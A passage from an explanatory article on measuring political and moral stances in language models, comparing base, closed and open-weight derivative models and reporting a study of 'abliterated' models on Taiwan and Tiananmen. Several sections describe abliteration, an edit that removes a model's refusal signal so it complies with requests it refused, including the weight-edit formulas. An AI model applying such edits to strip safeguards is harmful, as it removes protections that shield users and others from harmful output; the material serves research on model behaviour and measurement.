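# How far open-weight derivatives, base models and closed assistants differ in political and moral views

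## The kinds of model compared and what is meant by spread

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine, alter it and publish the result. Other developers keep the weights private and offer a closed assistant, which customers can reach only through an app or a programming interface. The flagship models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed. Researchers have compared how both kinds of model answer questions about taxes, abortion or whom a driverless car should spare, often using questionnaires written for people.

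Researchers have not settled whether a model's opinions stay the same after someone removes its refusals, the replies in which it declines to answer. They have also not settled whether the thousands of altered models now in circulation, taken together, cover a wider range of views than the closed assistants do. In this literature, "opinion" means a regularity in a model's output, and the comparison does not depend on whether a model believes anything.

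### From base model to derivative

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published its Olmo 3 models together with the intermediate stages, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first phase in which the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text and academic papers. The second phase used a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a shorter third phase included long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question about immigration with an answer or with more survey-style questions. The developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the second phase, so even this model was trained on some assistant-like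 text, and its responses do not exactly reflect the views found on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Direct preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developers reward answers that pass a check, such as whether a sum is correct. The Allen Institute for AI ran these stages separately for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first. The institute's download page for *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* lists the base model and a separate release after each stage, so an outsider can put the same political question to all four models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows the Olmo and Apertus model families from stage to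 stage in this way.

Ettinger and colleagues call a model "fully open" when its developer releases the training data and code as well as the weights. Most open-weight models don't meet that definition, and some are released without even their base model. Alibaba did not release the base model for Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside the company can measure how post-training affected its views.

Once a model's weights are public, other people make derivatives of it. On Hugging Face, the largest public repository, the Qwen family alone has 151,448, according to a 2026 Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards* lists four kinds. A fine-tune has had further training on a chosen set of examples.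 An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained and attached without changing the original. A merge combines several parents, for instance by averaging their parameters (*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, 2025). A quantised model is a copy that stores each parameter less precisely so that the file fits on a smaller machine. The user jondale offers one such copy, *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-GGUF*, for people who want to run that assistant at home.

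Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and found 146 over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's model, thirteen as quantised copies and five as fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had further derivatives.

Hugging Face's "base model" label can mislead, because uploaders use it to name the parent of their model, which is very often a finished assistant. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* covers a family of 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B, in which the instruction-tuned release had the most family connections. Many derivatives thus start from a model that already has an assistant's habits, including its refusals. Lineages also have gaps, because uploaders fill in the field themselves.

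### Abliterated models and what people expect of them

An abliterated model is a derivative whose maker has edited the weights to stop it refusing requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in the chat models it examined depended on one internal signal. Suppressing that signal made the models comply with harmful requests they had almost always refused. Abliteration builds this suppression into the weights without using new training data.

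Abliteration uses no new data, unlike the other common way of making an "uncensored" model, which is to train it further. For example, the American search company Perplexity made *R1 1776* by giving the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 additional training to remove what Perplexity describes as Chinese Communist Party censorship. It advertises the result as unbiased and factual. Additional training can introduce new opinions through the new examples, whereas an abliterated model has only its parent's weights with one signal removed.

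People nonetheless expect both to be free of the developer's politics, and they have some reason to. Chinese regulations require public AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid content that would incite the splitting of the country. Ko (2026) remarks in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* that a user in Taiwan who installs an uncensored build of a Chinese model may reasonably expect it to describe Taiwan without Beijing's framing. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator who teaches at National Taiwan University, also explains why the build might disappoint that user. Makers locate the refusal signal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones and check the edit on the same sort of request, without considering political stance at either step.

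Hartford's *uncensored models* defends making these models on the grounds that American popular culture is not the only culture: "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model." Hartford wants many models, each with a slant that its users have chosen, whereas Perplexity promises one model without a slant. The public supply of derivatives could meet either of these aims without meeting the other.

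### What a tester can see

Open weights let a tester hold nearly everything else constant. Ko compared two parent models with their abliterated derivatives, identified each file by its cryptographic fingerprint, and ran both members of a pair on the same machine with the same software and settings, so that only the weights differed. Ko also compared the files directly and found that, in the pair built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, exactly 100 of 843 blocks of weights had changed, all of which the maker had declared. This is good evidence of which blocks were edited but weaker evidence of what the edit was, since, as Ko concedes, a fine-tune confined to the same blocks would pass the same audit.

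The other advantage is that a tester who runs the model can usually read the probability it assigns to "yes" and "no" before it prints either. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 will both tend to print "yes", but their positions are hardly the same. The software for Ko's second pair, built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, did not report probabilities, so Ko drew 20 replies to each prompt and counted the answers. On the NVIDIA models, where both methods were possible, the two estimates correlated at 0.98.

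Testers have much less access to a closed assistant. Its weights, code and training data are hidden, as Laufer and colleagues point out, and testers can only send text and get text back, with token probabilities if the developer supplies them. Many services also put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's question, and the user may never see it. A few sentences there can change the answers a great deal. Ko scored answers about Taiwan's status from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). The abliterated Qwen model scored between −0.15 and +0.20, depending on whether the question was in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese or English. With a four-sentence system prompt that asserted Taiwan's sovereignty, the same model scored between +0.93 and +0.97.

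Services can also apply their own filters. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, a Chinese-language article on censorship in Qwen models from the news site anoni.net (2026), reports that SpeechMap, a public research project, received many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max and interpreted them as an extra layer of censorship in the service. An open-weight model hosted on someone else's server can sit behind a similar filter. A developer can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or telling anyone. A score for a closed assistant therefore describes a product on a particular date, and a later tester may be unable to reproduce it.

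### Refusal, stance and role-play

A refusal is a reply that declines to answer, and a stance is the position a model expresses when it does answer. Refusals can have a political tilt as a group, although no single refusal contains an opinion. Constantin (2026), in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, reports a study by the Oversight Board, a body funded by Meta, which found leading models twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. A model may still express a stance after its refusals are removed. Ko's original Qwen model refused in 23 of 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its abliterated version refused in none. The abliterated version still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of at least 0.77 in each of the three scripts, although its average score moved some way towards Taipei's position.

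Some replies neither refuse nor take a position. When Ko asked the NVIDIA models in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan's independence, both mostly replied in one sentence that NVIDIA researchers had trained them. Abliteration did not remove that sentence. A tester who counts only explicit refusals would record this reply as an answer, although it expresses no opinion.

Role-play is a separate matter. Many assistants, told to answer as a Texan rancher or a Swedish trade unionist, will voice positions that they do not give unprompted. Ko's system prompt is a mild case. Ko notes that the prompt supplied the claims that the test then asked about, so the high scores show how readily the model follows its context. A prompt asserting the opposite would presumably have worked too, though Ko did not try one. Even when a model can speak for almost anybody on request, a user who asks a question without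 a role-play prompt still gets its default stance, so a comparison between groups of models has to collect these defaults.

### Measuring spread

Spread is how far the models in a group differ from one another in stance, which is distinct from the group's average stance. Suppose a tester gives three groups of five models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. The invented scores below are for the economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

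| Group | Scores | Average | Range | Standard deviation | Models left of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | −8, −7, −7, −7, −6 | −7 | 2 | 0.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Even | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 16 | 5.7 | 1 of 5 |
| Outlier | −7, −7, −7, −7, 8 | −4 | 15 | 6.0 | 4 of 5 |

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average, calculated as the square root of the mean squared distance. Some studies divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of models, which gives slightly larger figures for small groups. The last column gives the share of models in one region of the map, which on a two-axis map is often a quadrant, such as economically left and socially libertarian.

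The clustered group has an extreme average and almost no spread, while the even group has an exactly centrist average and a wide spread. A headline that models "lean left" describes only the average. The outlier group has the largest standard deviation of the three, although four of its five models are identical and two users who each picked one at random would probably get the same politics. Only the share shows this, but it depends on where the tester draws the line, and it counts −5.1 and −10 as the same.

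Group size also affects the range, because adding models can widen it but never narrow it. Thousands of derivatives will therefore tend to have a wider range than a dozen closed assistants, even if both groups come from the same distribution of views. Duplicates can lower the standard deviation without changing which views a group contains. For example, adding five compressed copies of the middle model to the even group reduces it from 5.7 to 4.0. A tester may also prefer to weight models by use, since the 200 most downloaded models across all of Hugging Face account for 49.6% of downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Some of any measured spread is also measurement error.

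Removing refusals (abliteration) could change models' opinions without adding much variety. If it moved all five models in the clustered group two points to the right, their average would go from −7 to −5, and the abliterated models would differ from one another no more than their parents did. The parents would stay on the hub, however, so the range across all ten models would be 4, compared with 2 for the original five. If abliteration didn't change the models' positions, the range would stay at 2 even though the hub had five more models.

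## How a model's stance is measured and how the measurement goes wrong

Researchers measure a model's stance by asking it questions and turning its replies into numbers. The choice of test, wording and scoring rule changes the result, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

### Questionnaires and voting-advice tools

In the Political Compass Test, the model receives a statement such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong" and must pick one of four replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) send each statement in a separate call so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The points for each reply depend on the statement. To get the economic coordinate, they add up the points for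 the 18 economic statements, divide by 8 and add 0.38. For the social coordinate, they add up the points for the 43 social statements, divide by 19.5 and add 2.41. Both axes run from −10 to +10, and negative scores on the social axis are libertarian.

The one remaining statement does not affect the score. The test's owners do not publish the official weights, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed them by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the coordinates it returned. Switching a reply from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. A model that reverses its replies to two economic statements can therefore move more than two points.

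The 8values test works similarly but has four scales: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. Each scale splits 100% between its two poles, so a model that scores 86% for equality scores 14% for markets.

Voting-advice questionnaires compare the respondent with real politicians. The Swiss tool Smartvote asks about specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, coded "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and calculated a model's agreement with a party as

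Agreement = 100 × (1 − mean of (model's answer − politician's answer)² / 100²).

If the model answers "rather yes" and the politician "rather no", the answers are 50 apart and the agreement on that question is 75. A "yes" against a "no" gives an agreement of 0. The formula squares the gap, so large gaps lower agreement most, which may raise the scores of parties whose members give moderate answers. Barmettler repeated the calculation with unsquared distances, and agreement still ran in the same left-right direction for every model. The result is a profile of agreement with each Swiss party, so it doesn't translate directly into a position in American politics.

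### Probabilities, samples and open answers

To calculate how likely a model is to say yes, Ko asks for a bare yes or no, looks at the 20 likeliest first tokens of the reply, and adds up the probabilities of those that begin a yes and those that begin a no:

P(yes) = yes total / (yes total + no total).

If the yes tokens total 0.60 and the no tokens 0.20, P(yes) is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. The calculation ignores the other 0.20, which belongs to replies that start some other way. In Ko's models, yes and no together accounted for 98–100% of the probability on average, so it left out very little. But totals of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.75, even though a model with those totals would almost never answer yes or no. Debevc and colleagues apply the same idea to the four replies of the Political Compass Test and calculate the coordinate the model would get on average.

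Counting repeated replies, as Ko did for the Qwen models, is less precise. With 20 draws per prompt, chance alone produces a standard error of up to 0.11. On the NVIDIA models, the counts differed from the true probabilities by 0.06 on average and never fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from them. Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token, must be above zero for the draws. At zero the model gives practically the same reply every time, which looks like perfect stability. Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature did not remove the uncertainty but made the scores more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, especially in the Qwen models.

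A tester can also let the model answer in its own words and then have the text graded. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) collected 105 open replies from each of six models to each of 105 statements. A separate model, Mistral Small, then sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". Because it graded only whether the reply agreed with the statement, not whether the reply was left-wing, its own politics had less chance to affect the results. Wachter and colleagues also graded replies to 49 statements by hand on a left-right scale, but they did the grading themselves and knew what to expect from each model.

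Debevc and colleagues had each model classify its own free-text answer. When an answer ended in an explicit verdict such as "strongly disagree", the classification matched that verdict 95.0% of the time, but only 75.3% of the time for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B.

### Yes-saying and no-saying

Acquiescence is a tendency to answer yes regardless of the statement's content. Suppose a model's probability of answering yes is 0.6 for "the state should own the railways" and 0.2 for "private companies should own the railways". After an edit that makes the model more likely to say yes, the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. A tester would conclude that the model had moved left if they used only the first statement, or right if they used only the second. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 0.4 both before and after the edit, so the effect of acquiescence cancels out.

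In Ko's Traditional Chinese test of NVIDIA's Bolt, the abliterated version was more likely than its parent to generate the claim that Taiwan is a country (0.51 versus 0.22) and also the claim that it is part of the People's Republic of China (0.60 versus 0.42). Ko's main score, which subtracts the results for opposed statements from each other, rose by only 0.05 or 0.06.

The cancellation is exact only if yes-saying adds the same amount to P(yes) for both statements, and a probability near 0 or 1 tends to move less than one near the middle. For example, if an edit multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.5, a P(yes) of 0.62 would become 0.71 and one of 0.09 would become 0.13, so the difference would grow by 0.05 without any change of stance. Ko's averages for Bolt in Traditional Chinese went from 0.62 to 0.71 and from 0.09 to 0.12, so the small rise in their difference is weak evidence that the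 model's position changed.

Models can also be biased towards answering no. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") and then in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form produced 31% to 203% more replies on the "no" side. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where a no means agreement, four of the five models still leaned towards no. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, and none of the questions was political, so the results don't show which way a given model will lean on a question about taxes. Subtracting responses to opposed statements corrects for a lean in either direction.

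The Political Compass Test balances the direction of its statements only on the economic axis. Agreeing with nine of the economic statements moves the respondent right, and agreeing with the other nine moves them left. Debevc and colleagues count a 31 to 12 split among the social statements, so a strong habit of agreeing or disagreeing shifts a model's social score whatever its views.

### Wording, option order and language

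Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested which features of a test session change the score. They gave the test to four small open-weight models (from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families) with ten different instructions, such as "Choose one of the following options" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". They also tried two values for each of three decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words: the temperature, how many of the most likely tokens it may choose from, and the number of beams (draft continuations it develops in parallel before choosing one).

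The instruction had a statistically significant effect on all four models' economic scores, but only on Gemma's social score. On 8values it affected 14 of the 16 combinations of model and scale. Temperature and the number of eligible tokens had no significant effect on either test. The number of beams affected Falcon on both tests, and a few of the Llama and Mistral scores. Testers therefore gain more from trying several wordings than several temperatures. Giving both models in a matched pair the same wording removes part of the problem, but an altered model may react to that wording differently from its parent.

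The order of the answer options can produce a political position by itself. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. They present the options in four arrangements, reversing the order of the options, their letters or numbers, or both, and average the results. A model that chooses only by position or label then scores 0 on both axes.

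Language moves scores as well. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models in English, Spanish and French, using the test's official translations. These are their economic scores:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

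Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order on each axis between English and another language, although some pairs were almost tied to begin with. The spread across the five models also grew, from 1.4 points in English to 3.1 in Spanish and 6.6 in French, which testing only in English would not have shown. Almost all of the increase in French comes from GPT-3.5, since the other four models span about 1.4 points in English and 1.5 in French.

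Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked whether the translations caused the shifts between languages. With an independent machine translation, GPT-3.5 moved 5.6 points to the right in French, compared with 4.8 under the official version. Its shift in Spanish was 2.1 points under the official wording and vanished when they paraphrased the questionnaires. But they also cite Weeber and colleagues, who put voting-advice statements to six models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences between languages.

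### Scores near the centre

A model that answers at random scores zero on average on both axes of the Political Compass Test, so a score near the centre can mean moderate views or no views at all. Debevc and colleagues distinguished the two by measuring the share of individual answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which would be 0.50 by chance. Gemma 3 1B picked one of the "strongly" options for almost four fifths of the statements, but its answers cancelled out and it scored 0.50 on both axes. Gemma 3 27B scored about 0.70.

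Random answering can also create a false spread. Based on Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, the score from one set of random answers has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Five models that each took the test once and answered at random would therefore appear to have different opinions, whereas averaging each model's scores over many sessions would make them all appear centrist.

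This is a particular danger with base models, which may continue a questionnaire instead of answering it. Barmettler, citing Faulborn and colleagues, says base models start near the centre and move left with instruction tuning. Some of that movement could come from the model learning to answer the questions. Debevc and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they did not measure the size of this effect in base models. A tester can look for it by reporting how much probability the model puts on the permitted replies before rescaling, and whether it answers opposed statements consistently. Without those checks, a base model's score near zero is weak evidence about its politics.

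### Forced choice and open text

A forced-choice test makes the model take a side, which it might not do in conversation. Wachter and colleagues asked an open question ("To which degree do you agree or disagree...") that let models avoid taking a side. GPT-3.5 took no clear stance in 92.55% of its replies, and a small Llama model in 55.02%. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues required a single-digit answer, GPT-3.5 scored firmly left and libertarian in English, and only one of the 3,712 replies from all five models was unusable. The two studies used different statements and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5, but the answer format is probably the main reason their results differ.

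Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are much less ideological than earlier work suggested. That reasonably describes what a user sees after asking an open question. It doesn't show that the forced answers are meaningless, since a model could have a consistent leaning that appears only when someone insists on a choice.

The format may also change the side a model takes. Röttger and colleagues, cited by Wachter and colleagues, found that models gave substantively different answers in open text and on the four-point scale. Debevc and colleagues found that models scored 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian when they wrote an ordinary reply before choosing an option than when they chose directly, but these differences could be due to chance. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the differences were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These figures are rough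 because only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly between the two formats.

### Refusals as missing data

Refusals complicate any comparison between a model and its uncensored derivative, because the two answer different sets of questions. Suppose a test has 50 items, each scored from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The parent answers 30 of them, with an average of −0.4, and refuses the other 20. Its derivative gives the same 30 answers and also answers the other 20, with an average of +0.1. The derivative's overall score is

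(30 × −0.4 + 20 × 0.1) / 50 = −0.2.

The score has moved from −0.4 to −0.2, halfway to the centre, although the model has not changed a single answer. The size of the apparent change depends on what the tester does with the refusals:

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Parent | Derivative | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the average | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Count them as 0, the midpoint | −0.24 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
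| Compare only the 30 shared items | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

Only the last row shows whether the model changed its answers. But it excludes the 20 newly answered items, which may well be the most contentious. The tester should report those items separately, along with the number of refusals. Wachter and colleagues similarly fit one statistical model to whether a language model answers and another to the direction of its answers.

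Counting refusals as the midpoint can also understate how far apart models are. If two parent models answer the same 30 items with averages of −0.4 and +0.4, their answers are 0.8 apart. If each also refuses 20 items and those refusals are scored as 0, the gap shrinks to 0.48.

Barmettler replaced missing Smartvote answers with the midpoint and left out four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. The remaining models stayed clearly to one side of the average parliamentarian whatever value replaced the missing answers, but the results don't cover the views of the four excluded models. Kamal and colleagues discarded a whole test if a fine-tuned model failed to answer some of its questions.

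Refusals can also depend on the language and the amount of context. In Barmettler's second experiment, which asked models to vote on Swiss referenda, Gemini refused 98% of the questions when given a short German summary and 13% when given the full text. Mistral Large voted yes on 82% of proposals in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, compared with 17% in German, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower the 82% to about 48%.

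### The same models on two instruments

Barmettler also tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict how it responds to actual legislation. For the first test, Barmettler gave 72 models the Smartvote questionnaire in German, kept 66 of them (26 open-weight and 40 closed), and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. For the second, nine flagship models read extracts from the official voter booklets for 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026 and answered yes or no, in four languages and at three levels of detail. Barmettler dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro because of its refusals, which left GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, Mistral Large, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Command A, plus two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

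On Smartvote, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between how far right a party is and how much the model agreed with it. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda, where most models agreed best with Die Mitte ("The Centre") and the centre-right FDP. All eight models shifted towards the right (p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with eight models). A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right on the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

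How much the models differed also depended on the instrument. On Smartvote's main left-right dimension, the 66 models varied less than the politicians within four of the six parties. On the referenda in German, the share of yes votes ranged from 6% for Grok to 65% for Llama. This variation was not mainly ideological, since Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote. Mistral also rejected most of both kinds.

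Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills that involve trade-offs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less without becoming more right-wing. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it fits the other six models less well because their share of yes votes did not differ significantly from half. The main comparison also used only a short summary of each bill, while the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, so it did not cleanly contrast abstract principles with full trade-offs.

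Models may also have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 97.9% of the referenda. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority on votes held after a model's release, but the models with enough such votes to test had only a handful each. Barmettler also argues that memory could not explain the shift towards the centre, because knowing a result does not determine which party a model matches. This argument fails if the centrist parties were on the winning side more often than the others.

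Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a similar dependence when they replaced the Political Compass with the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. Scores still differed between languages, but GPT-3.5 no longer moved right on economics in Spanish. GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5, which had barely moved on the Political Compass, shifted left.

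## Political answers before and after refusals are removed

Ko's matched-pair study, published in October 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether removing a model's refusals changes its opinions. It covered the status of Taiwan and the Chinese army's suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Of the two abliterated derivatives, one answered almost exactly as its parent did, while the other's answers moved part of the way towards Taipei's position.

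### The two positions

The People's Republic of China (PRC) holds that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China's territory. It says the Republic of China (ROC) ceased to exist in 1949, when the PRC replaced it, and that only the Chinese people as a whole can decide Taiwan's future. The government in Taipei holds that the ROC, founded in 1912, is still a sovereign state. It says the ROC government moved to Taiwan in 1949 and now governs Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, whose voters directly elect the president.

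The word "China" is ambiguous in this dispute. The ROC Constitution distinguishes a "free area", which Taipei administers, from a "mainland area", and it does not use "China" as a name for the PRC. The Democratic Progressive Party, one of Taiwan's two main parties, resolved in 1999 that Taiwan is a sovereign country, that its current constitution calls it the ROC, and that its sovereignty covers only the islands. A Taiwanese reader could therefore accept "Taiwan is part of China" in one sense and reject it in another.

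The Chinese authorities called the 1989 protests a "turmoil" and then a "counter-revolutionary riot". The official death toll is usually given as 241, including soldiers, while other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand.

### The statement pairs and Index S

Ko used Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen family. All four files were compressed to roughly 2 bits per parameter, which lets a large model run on a single consumer graphics card. Members of the public, not Ko, had made the abliterated versions, and they used different methods. If r is the refusal signal, written as a list of numbers with length 1, the maker of the Bolt derivative replaced blocks of weights W that read the model's internal state with

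W − λ(Wr)rᵀ,

so that those blocks respond less to the signal (λ sets the strength). The Qwen derivative, according to its maker, uses an edit to the blocks that write to the internal state, so that they can no longer produce the signal:

W − r(rᵀW).

Ko compared the Qwen files and found 144 changed blocks, all of the declared kinds. The changes in Bolt also matched what its maker had declared.

The main test has 22 pairs of opposed statements. Sixteen concern Taiwan's sovereignty, three concern 1989, and three are controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. In each sovereignty pair, one statement fits the ROC's constitution and how Taiwan is actually governed, and the other gives the PRC position. In the 1989 pairs, the "ROC side" is the statement that Ko takes to match the documented record.

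Each statement appears in Traditional Chinese characters (standard in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau), Simplified characters (standard in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia) and English. Software converted the Traditional text to Simplified one character at a time, so the two Chinese versions use the same words. Ko also phrased each statement in three ways, such as "True or false?" and "Fact check", and asked for only a yes or no, which makes 396 prompts per model.

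The score for a pair is

d = average P(yes) for the ROC-side statement − average P(yes) for the PRC-side statement,

with each average taken over the three phrasings. For example, one pair asks whether the army opened fire on civilians in Beijing on 4 June 1989. In Traditional Chinese, the original Qwen gave the statement that it did a P(yes) of 0.57 and the denial a P(yes) of 0.58, so d = 0.57 − 0.58 = −0.01. The model did not distinguish the claim from its opposite. After abliteration the score for this pair was +0.63.

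Index S is the average of d over a group of pairs and runs from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). The original Qwen's refusals leave almost no missing data in it, because the models nearly always answered yes or no in this format.

Ko also asked 27 open questions, including what happened on 4 June 1989 and whether the model supports Taiwan's independence. Each model answered every question three times in each script, which produced 972 answers across the four models.

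### What changed in each model

All four models scored between +0.92 and +0.99 on the control pairs in every script, so they could follow the format and knew, for instance, that South Korea does not belong to North Korea. These are their scores on the contested topics:

| Model | Topic | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | Sovereignty | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
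| Bolt, abliterated | Sovereignty | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | Sovereignty | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | Sovereignty | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Bolt, original | 1989 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
| Bolt, abliterated | 1989 | +0.43 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Qwen, original | 1989 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Qwen, abliterated | 1989 | +0.52 | +0.42 | +0.67 |

Over the 19 contested pairs together, Bolt's score rose by 0.05 in Traditional Chinese, 0.06 in Simplified Chinese and 0.05 in English. The 95% intervals for these changes start at or just above zero. Qwen's score rose by 0.30, 0.25 and 0.38, with intervals well clear of zero. Separating the two sides of the pairs shows that the models changed in different ways:

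| Model and script | P(yes), ROC side | P(yes), PRC side |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Traditional | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.12 |
| Bolt, Simplified | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| Bolt, English | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.12 |
| Qwen, Traditional | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.33 |
| Qwen, Simplified | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.53 |
| Qwen, English | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.34 |

The abliterated Bolt answered yes more often on both sides. In English, the odds of a yes implied by these averages rose by a factor of about 1.6 on each side, which acquiescence alone could explain. In Simplified Chinese, they rose by a factor of about 1.5 on the ROC side and 1.2 on the PRC side, so the model may have shifted slightly towards the ROC side.

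Acquiescence can't explain Qwen's results, because its agreement with PRC-side statements fell in every script while its agreement with ROC-side statements rose. But its answers did not shift this way on every statement. The abliterated Qwen still gave "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" a P(yes) of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. This statement is paired with its opposite, that Taiwan is not part of the PRC. The pair's Traditional Chinese score moved towards Beijing, from −0.23 to −0.48, mainly because P(yes) for the opposite statement fell from 0.68 to 0.28.

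Its answers on 1989 also remained inconsistent. In Simplified Chinese, they supported both the claim that the movement was peaceful and pro-democracy (0.67) and the claim that the incident was a counter-revolutionary riot (0.60).

The original Qwen refused 26 of its 243 open questions, nearly all of them about 1989, while the abliterated version refused none. The original answered four questions about 1989, giving the official account and declining to go into detail. None of its 27 responses on the subject said that the army had fired on civilians.

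The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared in 166 of the original Qwen's answers, almost always within the first 80 characters. After abliteration it appeared in 115, 85 times near the start. The original also replied in Simplified characters to 42 of 81 prompts written in Traditional characters, while the abliterated version did so for 12. The abliterated Qwen still used official vocabulary, however. Asked in Traditional Chinese about the Tiananmen incident, it wrote that people usually call the event the June Fourth incident or the "1989 turmoil". Both versions of Bolt used such terms only when reporting what the Chinese government or its hardliners had said.

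Before the main study, Ko ran a pilot with 15 questions, each asked once, and reached a different conclusion. When asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, the original Bolt answered no and the abliterated one answered yes. Ko inferred that refusal training had hidden a pro-Beijing view and that abliteration exposed it. The main study reproduced the changed answer but did not support the inference. The original had been almost evenly split between yes and no, so a general rise in yes answers after abliteration was enough to change the result. With two other wordings of the question, P(yes) stayed below 0.10 in both versions, and Bolt's overall score moved slightly towards Taipei. In the pilot, the abliterated Bolt also named an invented hard-line politician and played down the death toll, but it did neither in the main study.

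### Script, name and system prompt

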